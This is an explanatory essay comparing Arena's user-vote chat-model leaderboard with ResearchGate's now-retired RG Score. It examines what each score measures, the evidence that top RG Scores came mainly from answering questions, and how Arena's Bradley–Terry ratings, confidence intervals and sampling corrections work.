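# User-vote leaderboards for chat models and the ResearchGate Score: capability, reputation and platform engagement

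## Two public scores and what they are taken to measure

User-vote leaderboards are public tables that rank chat models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, by how often people prefer one model's answer to another's. The website Arena runs the largest of them, and journalists, investors and AI companies widely read its ranking as a list of the most capable models. From 2012 to 2022, the academic network ResearchGate gave its members a ResearchGate Score, or RG Score, which it described as a measure of scientific reputation. Researchers who studied the highest RG Scores found that these came mainly from answering questions on the site. By analogy, a high Arena rating might also owe more to dealings with the platform than to a model's capability. The two scores are built differently enough that each part of this analogy needs testing.

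ResearchGate opened in 2008. Members set up a profile, list or upload papers, follow other researchers, and can ask or answer questions. Most seem to have used it passively. In a 2014 *Nature* survey of researchers, the most common reason active respondents gave for using the site was to keep a profile in case someone wanted to contact them, and only 15% said they commented there on research in their field (*Scientists Finally Catch On to Social Media*, Scientific American's reprint of *Nature*'s report).

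ResearchGate introduced the RG Score in August 2012. The chemistry magazine ChemistryViews explained at the launch that the score would reflect how other members interacted with a researcher's content, how often, and who those members were. ResearchGate described it as a metric of scientific reputation based on "how all of your research is received by your peers" (quoted in Lepori, Thelwall and Hoorani, 2018, *Which US and European Higher Education Institutions are visible in ResearchGate*). *A Critical Look at the ResearchGate Score* (Kraker and Lex, 2015) reports that members saw a single number beside their name and photograph, with a chart dividing it among publications, questions, answers and followers, and that the company updated the number every Thursday and sent it out in a weekly e-mail. ResearchGate phased the score out in August 2022 and never disclosed the formula (Teixeira da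 Silva, 2025, *The Now-Defunct ResearchGate Score and the Extant Research Interest Score*).

It is hard to establish who relied on the ResearchGate Score. In *Do ResearchGate Scores create ghost academic reputations?*, Orduna-Malea, Martín-Martín and colleagues (2017) worried that hiring and promotion committees might use it, because ResearchGate members could export a résumé showing their score and the site also advertised jobs. They did not document a committee doing so. In a blog post about the same work, Orduna-Malea and colleagues added that a high score might also impress funders and journalists. The University of Baghdad's *Requirements for Promotion* for its medical college include a ResearchGate page in the candidate's file, along with pages from Scopus and Google Scholar, two services that count citations, but the item does not mention a score.

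Lepori and colleagues cite survey evidence that a third of academic users paid attention to the site's metrics. They also thought that students choosing a university, or research managers looking for an easy ranking, might use the scores ResearchGate gave to institutions. Billie Swalla, an evolutionary biologist at the University of Washington, admitted to *Nature* that she compared herself with others by RG Score. *Nature*'s reporter called the score a "metric of social engagement", a description ResearchGate did not use. In Social Science Space's *ResearchGate Score* (2015), Peter Kraker, Katy Jordan and Elisabeth Lex inferred from ResearchGate's many e-mails that the score was meant to bring people back to the site.

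Arena requires much less of its users. According to Wikipedia's *Arena (AI platform)*, a visitor types a request, reads the answers of two unnamed models and votes for the better one, then sees the models' names. Each comparison is called a battle. Arena computes a model's vote rating from the outcomes of its battles, with a formula related to those that rank chess players. The ratings have no natural unit, so only the gaps between them are informative. LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, a third-party tracker that follows 200 of the ranked models, lists ratings from about 950 to about 1,530, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at the top of the general text table of 28 October 2026. Arena keeps separate tables for web development, search, documents, images, video and tasks that a model carries out in many steps.

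Older sources use other names for the site. It started in early 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a project of researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and belonged to the research collective LMSYS. In September 2024 it moved to its own address, lmarena.ai (LMSYS, *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena*, 2024). In April 2025 the researchers turned the project into a company, Arena Intelligence Inc., and adopted LMArena as the brand (McKay, *Chatbot Arena Rebrands as LMArena, Becomes a Company*). The site has been called Arena since 28 January 2026.

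Arena's audience has grown quickly. In June 2026 it reported more than 10 million monthly users and more than 82 million votes to date (Arena, 2026). *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, a 404 Media article reporting criticism of Arena, still describes it as the most popular way to find out which chatbots are best. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the paper behind that criticism, calls it the "go-to leaderboard" for the most capable systems. The evidence on investors is second-hand. AI Directory summarises a TechCrunch report that the rankings can influence funding, launch timing and marketing. The evidence on buyers of AI services is indirect. Arena has sold evaluations to businesses as well as AI laboratories since September 2025.

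The laboratories clearly care about the leaderboard and expect people to read it. By April 2025 they had tested more than 300 unreleased models on the site. That same month, in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the model it had entered was customised "to optimize for human preference". Arena also has a commercial reason to be even-handed. When it became a company, LMArena wrote that neutrality and trust would "always be essential to the success of our business".

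### Proxy, validity and capability

Suppose a householder picks a plumber from a website by star rating. The householder wants pipes that will still hold next winter, but nobody can observe that on the day of the job, so the stars serve as a proxy, a quantity that people measure in place of another that is harder to measure. Capability is how well the plumber can do the work, and the evidence for it is whether the pipes hold. For a chat model, capability is how well it can do tasks, and the evidence is whether the answer is correct or the program runs. Validity is the degree to which a score reflects what people say it measures, which for the plumber means how closely the stars follow the soundness of the joints. Customers who give the stars know whether the plumber came on time and cleaned up, but they don't know much about the joint behind the wall.

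A score is valid only for a particular claim, and Arena makes more than one claim for its ratings, which complicates any criticism of them. It describes its votes as the world's largest collection of data on human preferences, and few people would dispute that votes record preferences. It also describes the site as the place "where frontier AI capabilities are tested", and says that its users generate signals of usefulness in the real world. Those claims are stronger, and closer to what most readers of the ranking assume. With ResearchGate, the difficulty is the word "reputation". A reputation is what other people think of someone, so helping colleagues in public could reasonably count towards it, though how much it should count relative to a career of published research is a separate question.

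In a 2012 guest article for the news site Education Dive, ResearchGate's co-founder Madisch complained that universities judged individual scientists by the Journal Impact Factor, roughly the average number of citations that a journal's recent articles receive. A scientist's own paper may be cited far more or far less than others in the same journal. Madisch wanted a measure that counted everything a scientist does, online as well as in print. As examples to follow, he pointed to eBay, Airbnb and TaskRabbit, a marketplace for odd jobs, where customers' ratings help strangers decide whom to trust. He granted that people can forge reviews and game point systems, but thought the result was still far better than relying on luck and the Yellow Pages. The case for the RG Score therefore rested from the start on an analogy with customer ratings, which are the same kind of measure as Arena's votes.

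Madisch's concession about gaming illustrates Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. People work on whatever raises the number, and the number becomes less closely related to what they cared about.

### Three meanings of engagement

The claim that someone did well on a score by "engaging with the platform" can mean at least three things, and whether engagement raises the score depends on the meaning.

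Activity is how much the rated person or model does on the platform. For the plumber, it is the number of jobs taken through the website. For a ResearchGate member, it was posting questions and answers, uploading papers and following people, all of which members could choose to do more often. For a chat model, it is the number of battles the model appears in. The comparison seems weaker here because Arena, not the model, selects the pairings.

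Appeal is how much an answer pleases the user at the moment of voting. It overlaps a good deal with quality, since people like correct answers in clear prose, and clarity is a real merit. The two differ when something pleases the voter without making the answer better, or when confident prose keeps the voter from noticing a mistake. Appeal also played a small part on ResearchGate, where members could vote on one another's answers. Orduna-Malea and colleagues thought those votes might affect how much an answer added to the score.

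Provider access is what a model's maker gets from dealing with the leaderboard platform, such as private tests, users' prompts and records of votes. In 2025, for example, visitors to the site could try an image model under the code name "Nano-Banana" before they learned that it was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. ResearchGate has no obvious equivalent. A scientist could spend more time on the site than a colleague, but the published descriptions of the score don't mention private testing.

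The three kinds of engagement can affect a score independently. A score might be unaffected by activity but very sensitive to appeal, so evidence that one kind of engagement raises a rating does not show whether the other two do.

### Four tests

Whether more activity raises a score when quality stays the same depends largely on whether the score is a total or an average. A plumber whose customers each give four stars has collected 80 stars after 20 jobs and 800 after 200, but the average is four both times. The total grows with every job, while the average mostly gets steadier. The test for the RG Score is whether another hundred answers, no better than the last hundred, would raise it, and the test for Arena is whether another thousand battles would raise the score of a model that has not changed.

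Another test is whether someone who is very good but hardly takes part can reach the top. This case was not unusual on ResearchGate, where many members kept a profile and did little else, and Kraker, Jordan and Lex pointed out that the score missed whatever a researcher did outside the site. The equivalent on Arena is a strong model whose maker submits it once and has no further dealings with the company. A score could pass the test of activity and still fail this one, for instance if extra battles did not raise a rating but private testing did. A model that nobody has entered has no vote rating, so its absence from the table is not evidence of weakness.

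Researchers usually check a proxy by comparing it with outside measures, but the two will easily agree if the sample is mixed enough. Lepori and colleagues point out that in studies comparing RG Scores with citations, the strength of the match depends partly on having junior and senior researchers in the same sample. Almost any count, sensible or not, will rank a professor with thirty years of papers above a doctoral student, and a model from 2026 above one from 2023. Readers of a ranking mostly want to choose among the leaders, so a more useful check is whether the score still follows outside measures among the highest scorers. Those measures could be citations and prizes for scientists, or tasks with checkable results for models. They are also proxies, since citations are an imperfect guide to reputation and a set of exam questions covers only part of what people ask a chat model to do.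 A disagreement therefore does not by itself show which measure is wrong.

Can an outsider recompute the score? That takes both the formula and its input data, and a platform may publish one without the other. Kraker and Lex took their standard from the Leiden Manifesto, a 2015 set of principles for research metrics, which holds that "no one should accept a black-box evaluation machine". Part of their reason was that outsiders have great difficulty detecting manipulation of a score whose workings they cannot see. Openness does not make a score valid, since anyone can average a plumber's star ratings without learning whether the pipe joint behind the wall is sound. But when outsiders cannot recompute a score, the other three questions become much harder to answer, because critics have to infer how it works from the totals the platform chooses to display.

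## What went into the ResearchGate Score, and how far it strayed from reputation

The chart that came with each RG Score showed its four parts as percentages. In an example from Orduna-Malea and colleagues, a score might be 50% publications, 25% answers, 24% questions and 1% followers. Members could not tell what weights produced those percentages, or exactly which counts on a profile fed into each part.

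ResearchGate's help page described the score's components differently, as contributions, interactions and reputation. A contribution was anything a member shared on the site, and the page listed questions and answers alongside published papers, negative results and raw data (quoted in Orduña-Malea, Martín-Martín and Delgado López-Cózar, 2016, *ResearchGate como fuente de evaluación científica*). ResearchGate also said that interacting with high-scoring members raised a member's score more than interacting with low-scoring ones.

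Kraker and Lex welcomed credit for datasets and slides, and thought interactions had some place in a measure of academic reputation. Extra weight for high scorers reminded them of PageRank, Google's method of ranking web pages, in which a link counts for more if it comes from a page that many other pages link to. Similarly, an answer from a reputable researcher could earn more credit. But they objected that nobody outside the company could tell whether ResearchGate had carried out these ideas sensibly.

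Kraker's own score was 4.76 at the launch in August 2012, fell to 0.02 by November, then rose to 1.03 in December and stayed there until the following September. He had not removed any papers or unfollowed anyone, so ResearchGate most likely changed the algorithm. According to Orduña-Malea and colleagues, scores dropped again overnight in late 2015, without any announcement. Such changes made scores from different years impossible to compare. Teixeira da Silva writes that the RG Score could only go up, which these falls contradict. His complaint that it ignored failures such as retracted papers is better founded.

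One argument for secrecy is that academics might otherwise have worked on whichever ingredients raised their scores most, as Jordan (2015) speculated in *Exploring the ResearchGate score as an academic metric*. But the percentages on members' profiles already revealed a good deal about the algorithm, and researchers soon used them, with other displayed counts, to work out roughly what raised a score.

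### Journal prestige in ordinary scores

Jordan began in June 2015 with the simplest profiles she could find. She picked 30 academics who each had a score and a single paper, had posted no questions or answers, and had fewer than 1,000 profile views. Their scores rose with their impact points, ResearchGate's name for the sum of the impact factors of the journals in which a member had published. For someone with one paper, that sum is just one journal's impact factor. Orduna-Malea and colleagues give the line that Jordan fitted as:

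score = 1.562 × ln(impact points) + 1.5878

Here ln is the natural logarithm, so multiplying a member's impact points by ten adds 1.562 × 2.303, or about 3.6 points, to the score, whatever the starting total. A single paper in a journal with an impact factor of 1 would give a score of about 1.6, and one in a journal with an impact factor of 10 about 5.2. Each further impact point therefore adds less to the score than the last. Kraker, Jordan and Lex (2015) speculated in *The ResearchGate Score* that ResearchGate chose the logarithm to encourage less experienced academics, who gain most from their early papers.

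The formula does not include citations to the author's own paper, so a widely cited article and an ignored one in the same journal would have earned their authors the same score. This is a serious gap in a measure of reputation, because a few articles receive most of a journal's citations. Kraker and colleagues cite a study in which the more-cited half of a journal's articles received ten times as many citations as the other half. Impact factors also leave out conference papers and books, where much of the important work in computer science and the humanities appears.

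ResearchGate seems to have applied impact factors carelessly as well. An impact factor covers only articles from the previous two years, so only the 2013 and 2014 figures can apply to a paper from 2012. Kraker and Lex looked up two journals in their own field and found that ResearchGate gave every paper in a journal the same impact factor, whatever its date. In both cases, the number matched the journal's highest impact factor since 2010. An old paper could thus gain credit from citations to articles other people wrote decades later.

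Jordan then added 30 academics with several publications and another 30 who had also asked and answered questions. A regression, which estimates how much each of several factors adds to a score, accounted for 95% of the variation in the 90 academics' scores. Impact points alone accounted for 68%, and the number of answers was the next strongest predictor. She concluded that the score depended mainly on journal impact factors, with "little influence of social interactions". She added that this might have been because of the formula or because so few members discussed anything on the site.

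She was right to be cautious, because if hardly anyone answers questions, a score that rewards answers generously will still look like a measure of publications. Her study was also small for the number of possible ingredients she tried. Orduna-Malea and colleagues warn of overfitting, in which a formula fits the chance features of one sample and then fails on another.

### The highest scores

In August 2016, Orduna-Malea and colleagues identified 104 ResearchGate members, whom they called outliers, with a very high RG Score or a very high count of something else, such as followers, answers, publications or citations. They started with a list of members who had more than 100 points, then checked each person's followers and the people each one followed until they found no new names above 100.

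For comparison, they searched ResearchGate for scientists who had won a Nobel Prize in medicine, chemistry, physics or economics between 1975 and 2015. They found 73, of whom 67 had a score. They had also recorded the figures of four other researchers, from a doctoral student to a full professor, every week for six weeks that spring.

The table gives the rank correlations between the RG Score and other counts in the two large samples. A value of 1 means that two counts put people in exactly the same order, 0 means the orders are unrelated, and −1 means one order is the reverse of the other.

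| Count on the profile | 104 outliers | 65 Nobel laureates |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Questions | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Followers | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Publications | −0.21 | 0.87 |
| Citations | −0.09 | 0.68 |
| Impact points | −0.07 | 0.95 |

The RG Score ranked the laureates nearly as their impact points would have. Publications supplied the entire score for 64 of the 67. The main exception was the physicist Gerard 't Hooft, who got 20% of his 46.67 points from answers and 3% from questions. Without those points he would have had about 36 and would not have been among the top 25 laureates.

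Scores above 100 had a very different makeup. Answers were the largest part of the score for all but one of the 26 members the researchers found in that range, and the exception got 48% from questions. Two of the 26, with 215.03 and 109.8 points, had no points from publications.

Adam B. Shapiro had the highest score, 439.82 points, of which about 35 (8%) came from publications and the other 405 from answers. The highest-scoring Nobel laureate was Paul Greengard, who shared the 2000 prize in physiology or medicine. He had 54.18 points, all from publications. Shapiro's total was about eight times Greengard's, even though Greengard had more points from publications. Nothing suggests that Shapiro did anything improper. He had posted 2,889 answers, and ResearchGate's formula gave answers very heavy weight.

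Those answers apparently did not have the steeply diminishing returns that publications had. This differs from Jordan's regression, in which answers also had diminishing returns and 2,889 of them would have been worth only about 10 points. ResearchGate may have changed the formula between the two studies, or the pattern Jordan found may never have held for people who answered so much.

A year later, the gap had widened. *The ResearchGate score rewards academics active participation on the platform* (Orduna-Malea, Martín-Martín and colleagues, 2017) reported that Greengard had gained 0.05 points and Shapiro 235. It concluded that members who only listed their publications faced a hidden ceiling of about 60, however many citations or downloads they received. Unlike Arena's ratings, the score kept adding up activity, so members who kept answering questions faced no such limit.

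The ceiling on points from publications alone is a little uncertain. In their journal article, Orduna-Malea and colleagues write that answers were the main source of every score above 60, but they also mention a member with a score of 92.73 whose largest component was publications. If that ceiling holds, at least 33 of the member's points came from other components.

The weekly records suggest that reads added little to the score of a member who did not join in discussions. One researcher gained 1,504 reads in the six weeks and added seven publications, none of them in a journal with an official impact factor, and the score rose by 0.09. Another gained 1,006 reads and 21 citations but lost 0.86 impact points by removing some duplicate papers, and the score fell by 0.17. Four people over six weeks are slight evidence, but their records fit the other findings. The 2016 Spanish article joked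 that answering questions led to heaven and publishing in high-impact journals led to purgatory.

#### Followers and votes

Followers added almost nothing directly to a member's ResearchGate Score. They contributed to the scores of only two of the 104 outliers, making up 1% of one score and 3% of the other. The member with 3% had 1,152 followers, while another with 4,737 got nothing from them. Orduña-Malea and colleagues also found a profile with 1,492 followers, some with scores above 100, where followers contributed 0%. The bonus ResearchGate promised for connections with high scorers did not appear in the followers' part of the score. Followers could still have helped indirectly, by reading a member's answers and voting for them.

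Something like that probably did happen, because answers varied greatly in value. The outlier with the most answers had posted 9,853 and got about 74 points from them. Shapiro got more than five times as many points from less than a third as many answers, or nearly 19 times as many points per answer. If votes, and perhaps the voters' reputations, helped set an answer's value, as Orduna-Malea and colleagues suspected, Shapiro's score reflected how much colleagues liked his answers as well as how many he posted. Approval from colleagues is closer to reputation than a count of posts is. But ResearchGate never disclosed the rule, and a change in the formula might also explain some of the difference.

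### What the samples can support

The correlations among the outliers are weaker evidence than they look because of how the researchers chose the sample. A member could qualify with very many citations or very many answers, but someone with an ordinary number of both would usually be left out. Sampled members with few citations were therefore likely to be extreme in some other way, often in answers. This kind of selection can create a negative correlation between two counts that are unrelated among members in general.

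The way the outliers were selected seems to have distorted the correlation between citations and answers. It was −0.72 among the outliers, but 0.07 among the laureates, whom the researchers had not picked for either count. The −0.72 is therefore weak evidence that heavy answerers neglect their research. The correlation of −0.09 between citations and the RG Score has a similar weakness, because the sample combined highly cited people who seldom answered questions with less cited people who answered many. Combining the two groups could have hidden a positive relationship between citations and scores within each. The authors acknowledge that their samples were artificial, and explain that ResearchGate offered no complete list of members from which to draw a better one.

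The percentages came from ResearchGate's own breakdown of each person's score, so unlike a correlation, they do not depend on who else was in the sample. The same is true of Shapiro's 405 points from answers and of the two members who passed 100 points without any from publications. These cases show that members could reach the top of the ranking without a distinguished body of research, but they are little evidence about the millions of members further down.

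The laureates' 0.95 correlation between score and impact points mostly reflects how ResearchGate calculated the score, since impact points were almost certainly an ingredient. It is less informative about whether the score captured a laureate's standing among other scientists. The 0.68 correlation with citations is a somewhat better check, because citations reflect how often others used a scientist's own work.

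Studies of less extreme groups have given mixed results. In their review, Lepori and colleagues report a correlation of 0.9 between RG Scores and Google Scholar citations in a sample of junior and senior researchers who study citations. A study of leading management scholars in Taiwan found no relationship between the score and performance.

Taken with Jordan's results, this evidence suggests that the RG Score mostly reflected how much members had published, and in which journals, except for the few at the very top, whose scores came mostly from answering questions. A committee using it to compare two ordinary candidates, who had listed papers and done little else on the site, would have been looking at something close to a sum of impact factors, with all the faults of that sum. Anyone using the highest scores to find the leading scientists would instead have found the members most active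 in answering questions.

### Attempts to reproduce the score

Outsiders never managed to recompute the score reliably. Orduna-Malea and colleagues tried many types of formula on their own data. For the laureates, the best one used only the number of publications and came within 5 points of the true score in 45 of 65 cases. For the outliers, even the best formula came that close in only 16 of 104 cases. Jordan's simple line put the laureates in nearly the right order, with a correlation of 0.95, but did not work for the outliers. It also underestimated scores for established researchers. It would give Shapiro about 10 points for his 213 impact points, although ResearchGate credited his publications with about 35.

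The researchers warn against reading much into any formula that fit, because they tried so many on so few people that some were almost bound to do well by chance. They also could not exclude rules that depended on one another, such as questions counting only for members who also gave answers.

They also compared the RG Score with the ten principles of the Leiden Manifesto and judged that it did not fully meet any of them, though they gave ResearchGate some credit, for instance for asking members to confirm that they had written the papers on their profiles. Besides the secrecy, some failures are clear. ResearchGate made no allowance for differences between fields, and it printed scores to two decimal places without any indication of error. Other verdicts are weaker evidence against the score. For example, the principle that numbers should support expert judgement is mainly advice to the people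 who use a metric, and a hiring committee could ignore it with a transparent score or follow it with a bad one.

That safeguard was weak. In a self-experiment, Meier and Tunger (2018) entered other people's publications as their own, and their score improved dramatically. With no academic publications of their own, they ended up above almost half of all ResearchGate users. Outscoring those users may not have been very hard. In their *Survey on opinions and usage patterns for the ResearchGate platform*, Meier and Tunger (2018) found that 83% of 695 scientists spent less than an hour a week on the site. They had sent invitations to 10,000 addresses, and people with no interest in ResearchGate were probably the least likely to reply. Even so, a score that could be raised so easily with other people's papers was poor evidence of scientific reputation.

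### Whether answering questions deserved the credit

Some of the activity outside publications is useful to research. A scientist who explains a laboratory method to a stranger helps research, but this work is not credited in journals or citation databases. Lepori and colleagues point out that such help may matter most to academics outside large research departments. They also cite a study in which fast, long and focused answers from authoritative researchers tended to get good ratings on ResearchGate.

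Orduna-Malea and colleagues accept most of this. They regard activity on the site as probably beneficial, and leave open whether other scientists would accept a score based on it as a sign of contributions to research. They object to how much each component counted toward the score, and to ResearchGate not disclosing this. A reader who saw one researcher with a score of 439.82 and another with 54.18, both presented as measures of scientific reputation, had no reason to suspect that the difference came from answers to questions on the site.

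It is harder to tell whether the score reflected the quality of answers. Jordan mentions research in which the RG Score predicted how good people thought an answer was, but notes that this may be circular if ResearchGate already used answer quality to calculate the score. Teixeira da Silva collected examples of joke questions, meaningless answers and copied answers. These examples are good reasons not to count posts blindly, but they don't show how many points such posts earned. The large differences in how much answers were worth suggest that ResearchGate did more than count posts.

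The score also favoured behaviour useful to ResearchGate. Copiello and Bonifaci (2018), in *A few remarks on ResearchGate score and academic reputation*, found that it also depended on the proportion of a member's publications uploaded as full texts, a factor the earlier study had not considered. Full texts bring readers to the site, as discussions do. Copiello and Bonifaci concluded that the RG Score served the company's business strategy much more than it measured reputation. Free access to papers also helps science, but researchers got no credit in the score for equally useful work elsewhere, such as putting the same paper in a university archive or answering the same question by e-mail.

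### Scores for whole universities

ResearchGate also added up its members' scores for each university. In *ResearchGate* (2015), Thelwall and Kousha tested whether the site's statistics followed established academic standing by comparing them with five well-known university rankings, using data from October 2013.

Total impact points correlated moderately with the rankings (0.37 to 0.61), and the total RG Score correlated less (0.20 to 0.48). Thelwall and Kousha then kept only the 74 universities to which every ranking gave an exact place, which left mostly the leading institutions. The correlations for impact points hardly changed in four of the five rankings. Those for the RG Score fell to between −0.08 and 0.25, so the score was almost no guide to which leading universities ranked higher. Thelwall and Kousha inferred that the most active ResearchGate members did not particularly belong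 to the highest-ranked institutions.

University size explains some of the remaining agreement. A large university has more staff to write papers and more members whose scores go into the total. When Thelwall and Kousha divided the figures by the number of members, the correlations with the rankings fell. Lepori and colleagues, who studied 6,613 institutions in Europe and the United States, also concluded that a university's RG Score mainly reflected how much research it produced. The university figures therefore partly support ResearchGate's data, especially impact points, but offer only weak support for the RG Score.

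### The Research Interest Score

When ResearchGate announced in March 2022 that it would retire the RG Score, it already had another measure, the Research Interest Score, which remains on members' profiles. Teixeira da Silva sets out its four ingredients and their weights:

| What other members do with a researcher's work | Weight |
|---|---|
| Read it without opening the full text | 0.05 |
| Read the full text | 0.15 |
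| Recommend it | 0.25 |
| Cite it | 0.5 |

One citation counts as much as two recommendations or ten of the lightest reads. Members cannot raise their score by reading or citing their own work, and a read counts only if the reader has logged in. Questions and answers no longer have a weight of their own, so posting them raises the score only if other members read them.

The new score is still a running total, so a long career helps, and a retraction does not reduce it. Researchers can also raise one another's scores by agreeing to cite each other. Teixeira da Silva notes that ResearchGate has not explained its choice of weights or the exact equation. In *Research Interest*, Copiello (2019) found signs that the real algorithm was more complicated than the published description. He also found that citations essentially determined the score, so it added very little to an ordinary citation count.

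## How votes between two answers become a rating

Arena's vote rating is an estimate of how often a model would win, not a running total like ResearchGate's, so a model can appear in ten times as many battles without gaining a point.

### From a prompt to a vote

Suppose someone asks Arena to plan a week's walking in Norway. Two unnamed models answer, and the user votes for the better answer, "tie" or "both are bad". The user can keep chatting with both models before voting. Arena tries to discard conversations that mention a model's name or maker, because the user may then know which model is which. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, who built the site, chose comparisons over scores because they could not expect so many different people to score consistently (*Chatbot Arena*, 2024).

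Since a redesign in May 2025, users have been able to ask a follow-up question after voting. Arena then draws two new models and gives both the conversation so far, including the winning answer. According to LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, about 70% of votes were the first in their session, and the rest came from these continued conversations.

When choosing two models for a battle, Arena's 2024 design favoured the pair whose uncertainty would fall most with one more vote, though *The Leaderboard Illusion* found no evidence that the site was using this rule in 2025. The current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (April 2026), typically gives every public model the same chance of being chosen, with extra battles for new and leading models. At least one model in each battle must be public, but the other can be unreleased. Arena lists a public model once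 its rating has settled, which takes at least 1,000 votes.

### The Bradley–Terry formula

The Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, gives each competitor a single strength. On Arena's scale, the chance that model A beats model B is:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

R_A and R_B are the two ratings. If they are equal, the power of ten is 1 and each model has an even chance. If A leads by 100 points, the exponent is −100/400, or −0.25. Ten to that power is about 0.56, so A should win 1/1.56, or 64%, of battles. A 50-point lead means winning about 57%, and a 10-point lead just over 51%. The 10 and 400 are conventions from chess ratings.

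Arena estimates the models' strengths from the votes by finding the set of ratings that would have made the recorded results most probable. A tie counts as half a win for each side, according to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025). The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 200 points to every model would not change its predictions. Arena set the scale by fixing the rating of one old model, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, at 1,114. On that scale, a model rated 1,500 should beat Mixtral in about 90% of battles.

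Arena originally used Elo, which chess organisations use to update a player's rating after each game. Elo gives recent games more weight, which makes sense for a player who may be improving. But Arena assumes that a listed model stays the same, and *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) explains that the Bradley–Terry model gives old and new votes equal weight. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024) adds that if a model has a true strength, a rating fitted to all the votes at once approaches it as votes accumulate, while a rating updated after each vote does not.

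### Why extra battles do not raise a rating

Suppose a model wins 550 of 1,000 battles against opponents all rated 1,400. Solving the formula for the model's lead gives 400 × log₁₀(550/450), or about 35 points, so its rating is about 1,435. If it wins 5,500 of 10,000 battles against the same opponents, its rating is the same because the ratio of wins to losses hasn't changed.

This also holds when the opponents differ in strength. The basic fit chooses ratings at which every model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. If every pairing happens ten times as often with the same share of wins, both numbers grow tenfold and the ratings stay the same. On ResearchGate, by contrast, each of Adam Shapiro's 2,889 answers could add to his total. Under a rule like Arena's, the number of answers would have affected only how precisely the site could estimate their average quality.

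A rating becomes more precise with more battles. The usual way to express the uncertainty from a limited number of votes is a 95% confidence interval. In this example, the interval is about 22 points either side of the rating after 1,000 battles and 7 points after 10,000. Real intervals would be a little wider, because these figures treat the opponents' ratings as known. Halving an interval takes four times as many votes. Arena calculates its intervals by a method that remains valid in large samples even if the Bradley–Terry model is only roughly right. However, an interval covers only the chance variation in votes, so it would be just as narrow if most voters had made the same mistake.

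Activity alone therefore does not raise a vote rating, though luck can change it when there are few votes. In March 2025, researchers at the AI company Cohere entered two identical copies of their model Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the two confidence intervals overlapped and that the gap was ordinary statistical noise. This explanation fits the results, since the scores were 17 points apart and each interval extended about 20 points either way. More battles would have tended to bring the scores closer together. A company that can test many versions privately and publish only the best has more to gain from such noise.

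### Ranks and rank spreads

In November 2025, Arena began publishing a raw rank and a rank spread for each model. The raw rank is a model's place when all models are sorted by rating. The rank spread gives the best and worst places that the confidence intervals allow. A model's best rank is one more than the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. Its worst rank is one more than the number of other models whose intervals reach above the bottom of its own.

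The ratings and intervals below come from an example in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the software behind the tables, using votes from 2025. The ratings look low because the example does not fix Mixtral at 1,114. The rank spreads follow Arena's rule but compare only the ten models listed in the example, so some of the worst ranks could be worse if the other models were included.

| Model | Rating | 95% interval | Raw rank | Rank spread |
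|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,124 | 1,118–1,131 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March preview | 1,098 | 1,082–1,114 | 2 | 2–6 |
| Grok 4 | 1,093 | 1,078–1,108 | 3 | 2–8 |
| o3 | 1,079 | 1,073–1,086 | 4 | 2–9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,061 | 1,055–1,067 | 10 | 6–10 |

Grok 4 ranks third, but the votes are consistent with any rank from second to eighth. Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead is much more certain.

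Rank spreads can also make two models look closer than they are. Arena describes models as tied if their spreads overlap, so the March preview and Gemini 2.5 Flash are tied because both could be sixth. Yet the preview's whole interval lies about 15 points above Flash's. The spreads overlap only because several other models have uncertain places between them. Ratings and their intervals are better for comparing two particular models.

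### Unequal sampling

The argument that extra battles leave a rating unchanged depends on the Bradley–Terry model's assumptions, including that the recorded battles are a fair sample of how each model performs. Changing a model's mix of opponents can violate this assumption, but showing the model more often does not by itself.

Suppose a chat model wins 70% of its battles against X and 50% against Y, both rated 1,400. If nine-tenths of its 1,000 battles are against X, it wins 68% overall and appears to lead both opponents by 131 points. If nine-tenths are against Y, the same model wins 52% and appears to lead by 14. This could not happen if the Bradley–Terry model held exactly, because equally rated opponents would be equally hard to beat, but real chat models have particular strengths and weaknesses.

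Arena corrects for this by giving more weight to votes from pairings it draws less often. In the example, counting X and Y equally gives a lead of 70 points whichever opponent came up more. Arena says that with this reweighting its scores "remain unbiased" however it sets the sampling probabilities. This is reasonable for pairs it sometimes draws, but reweighting cannot supply results for pairs that never meet, and a few heavily weighted votes produce a wide interval.

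*The Leaderboard Illusion* found large differences in how often Arena showed different companies' models. A single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, while the highest figure for Reka, a small company, was 3.3%. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often "to improve the user experience". If those rates continued for the same number of days, the interval around the more visible model's rating would be about a third as wide, but its expected rating would be the same. The rarely shown model's rating would be about as likely to be too high as too low. Extra battles do give a company more users' prompts, a form of provider access that can help it in other ways.

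Some votes also come from conversations that favour one of the two models. LMArena found that including votes from later in a session lowered the score of every Gemini model and raised the scores of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick. Gemini models did better when the earlier winning answer had come from another Gemini model. This suggests that a model can more easily continue a conversation written in a style similar to its own.

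Arena had a similar problem in 2026, after it began turning a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into battles. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, these votes favoured the answer on the left, and also favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. Arena now adds a term to the formula for each bias and estimates its size along with the ratings. Style control, its adjustment for length and formatting, works the same way, and such terms can remove only the biases that someone has noticed.

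### One scale of strength

The formula also assumes that a single number can predict how a model will do against every opponent. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 50, then A leads C by 150 and is expected to win about 70% of their battles, even if voters have never compared the two. This makes it possible to rank hundreds of models without testing every pair, but people's preferences may not fit on a single scale.

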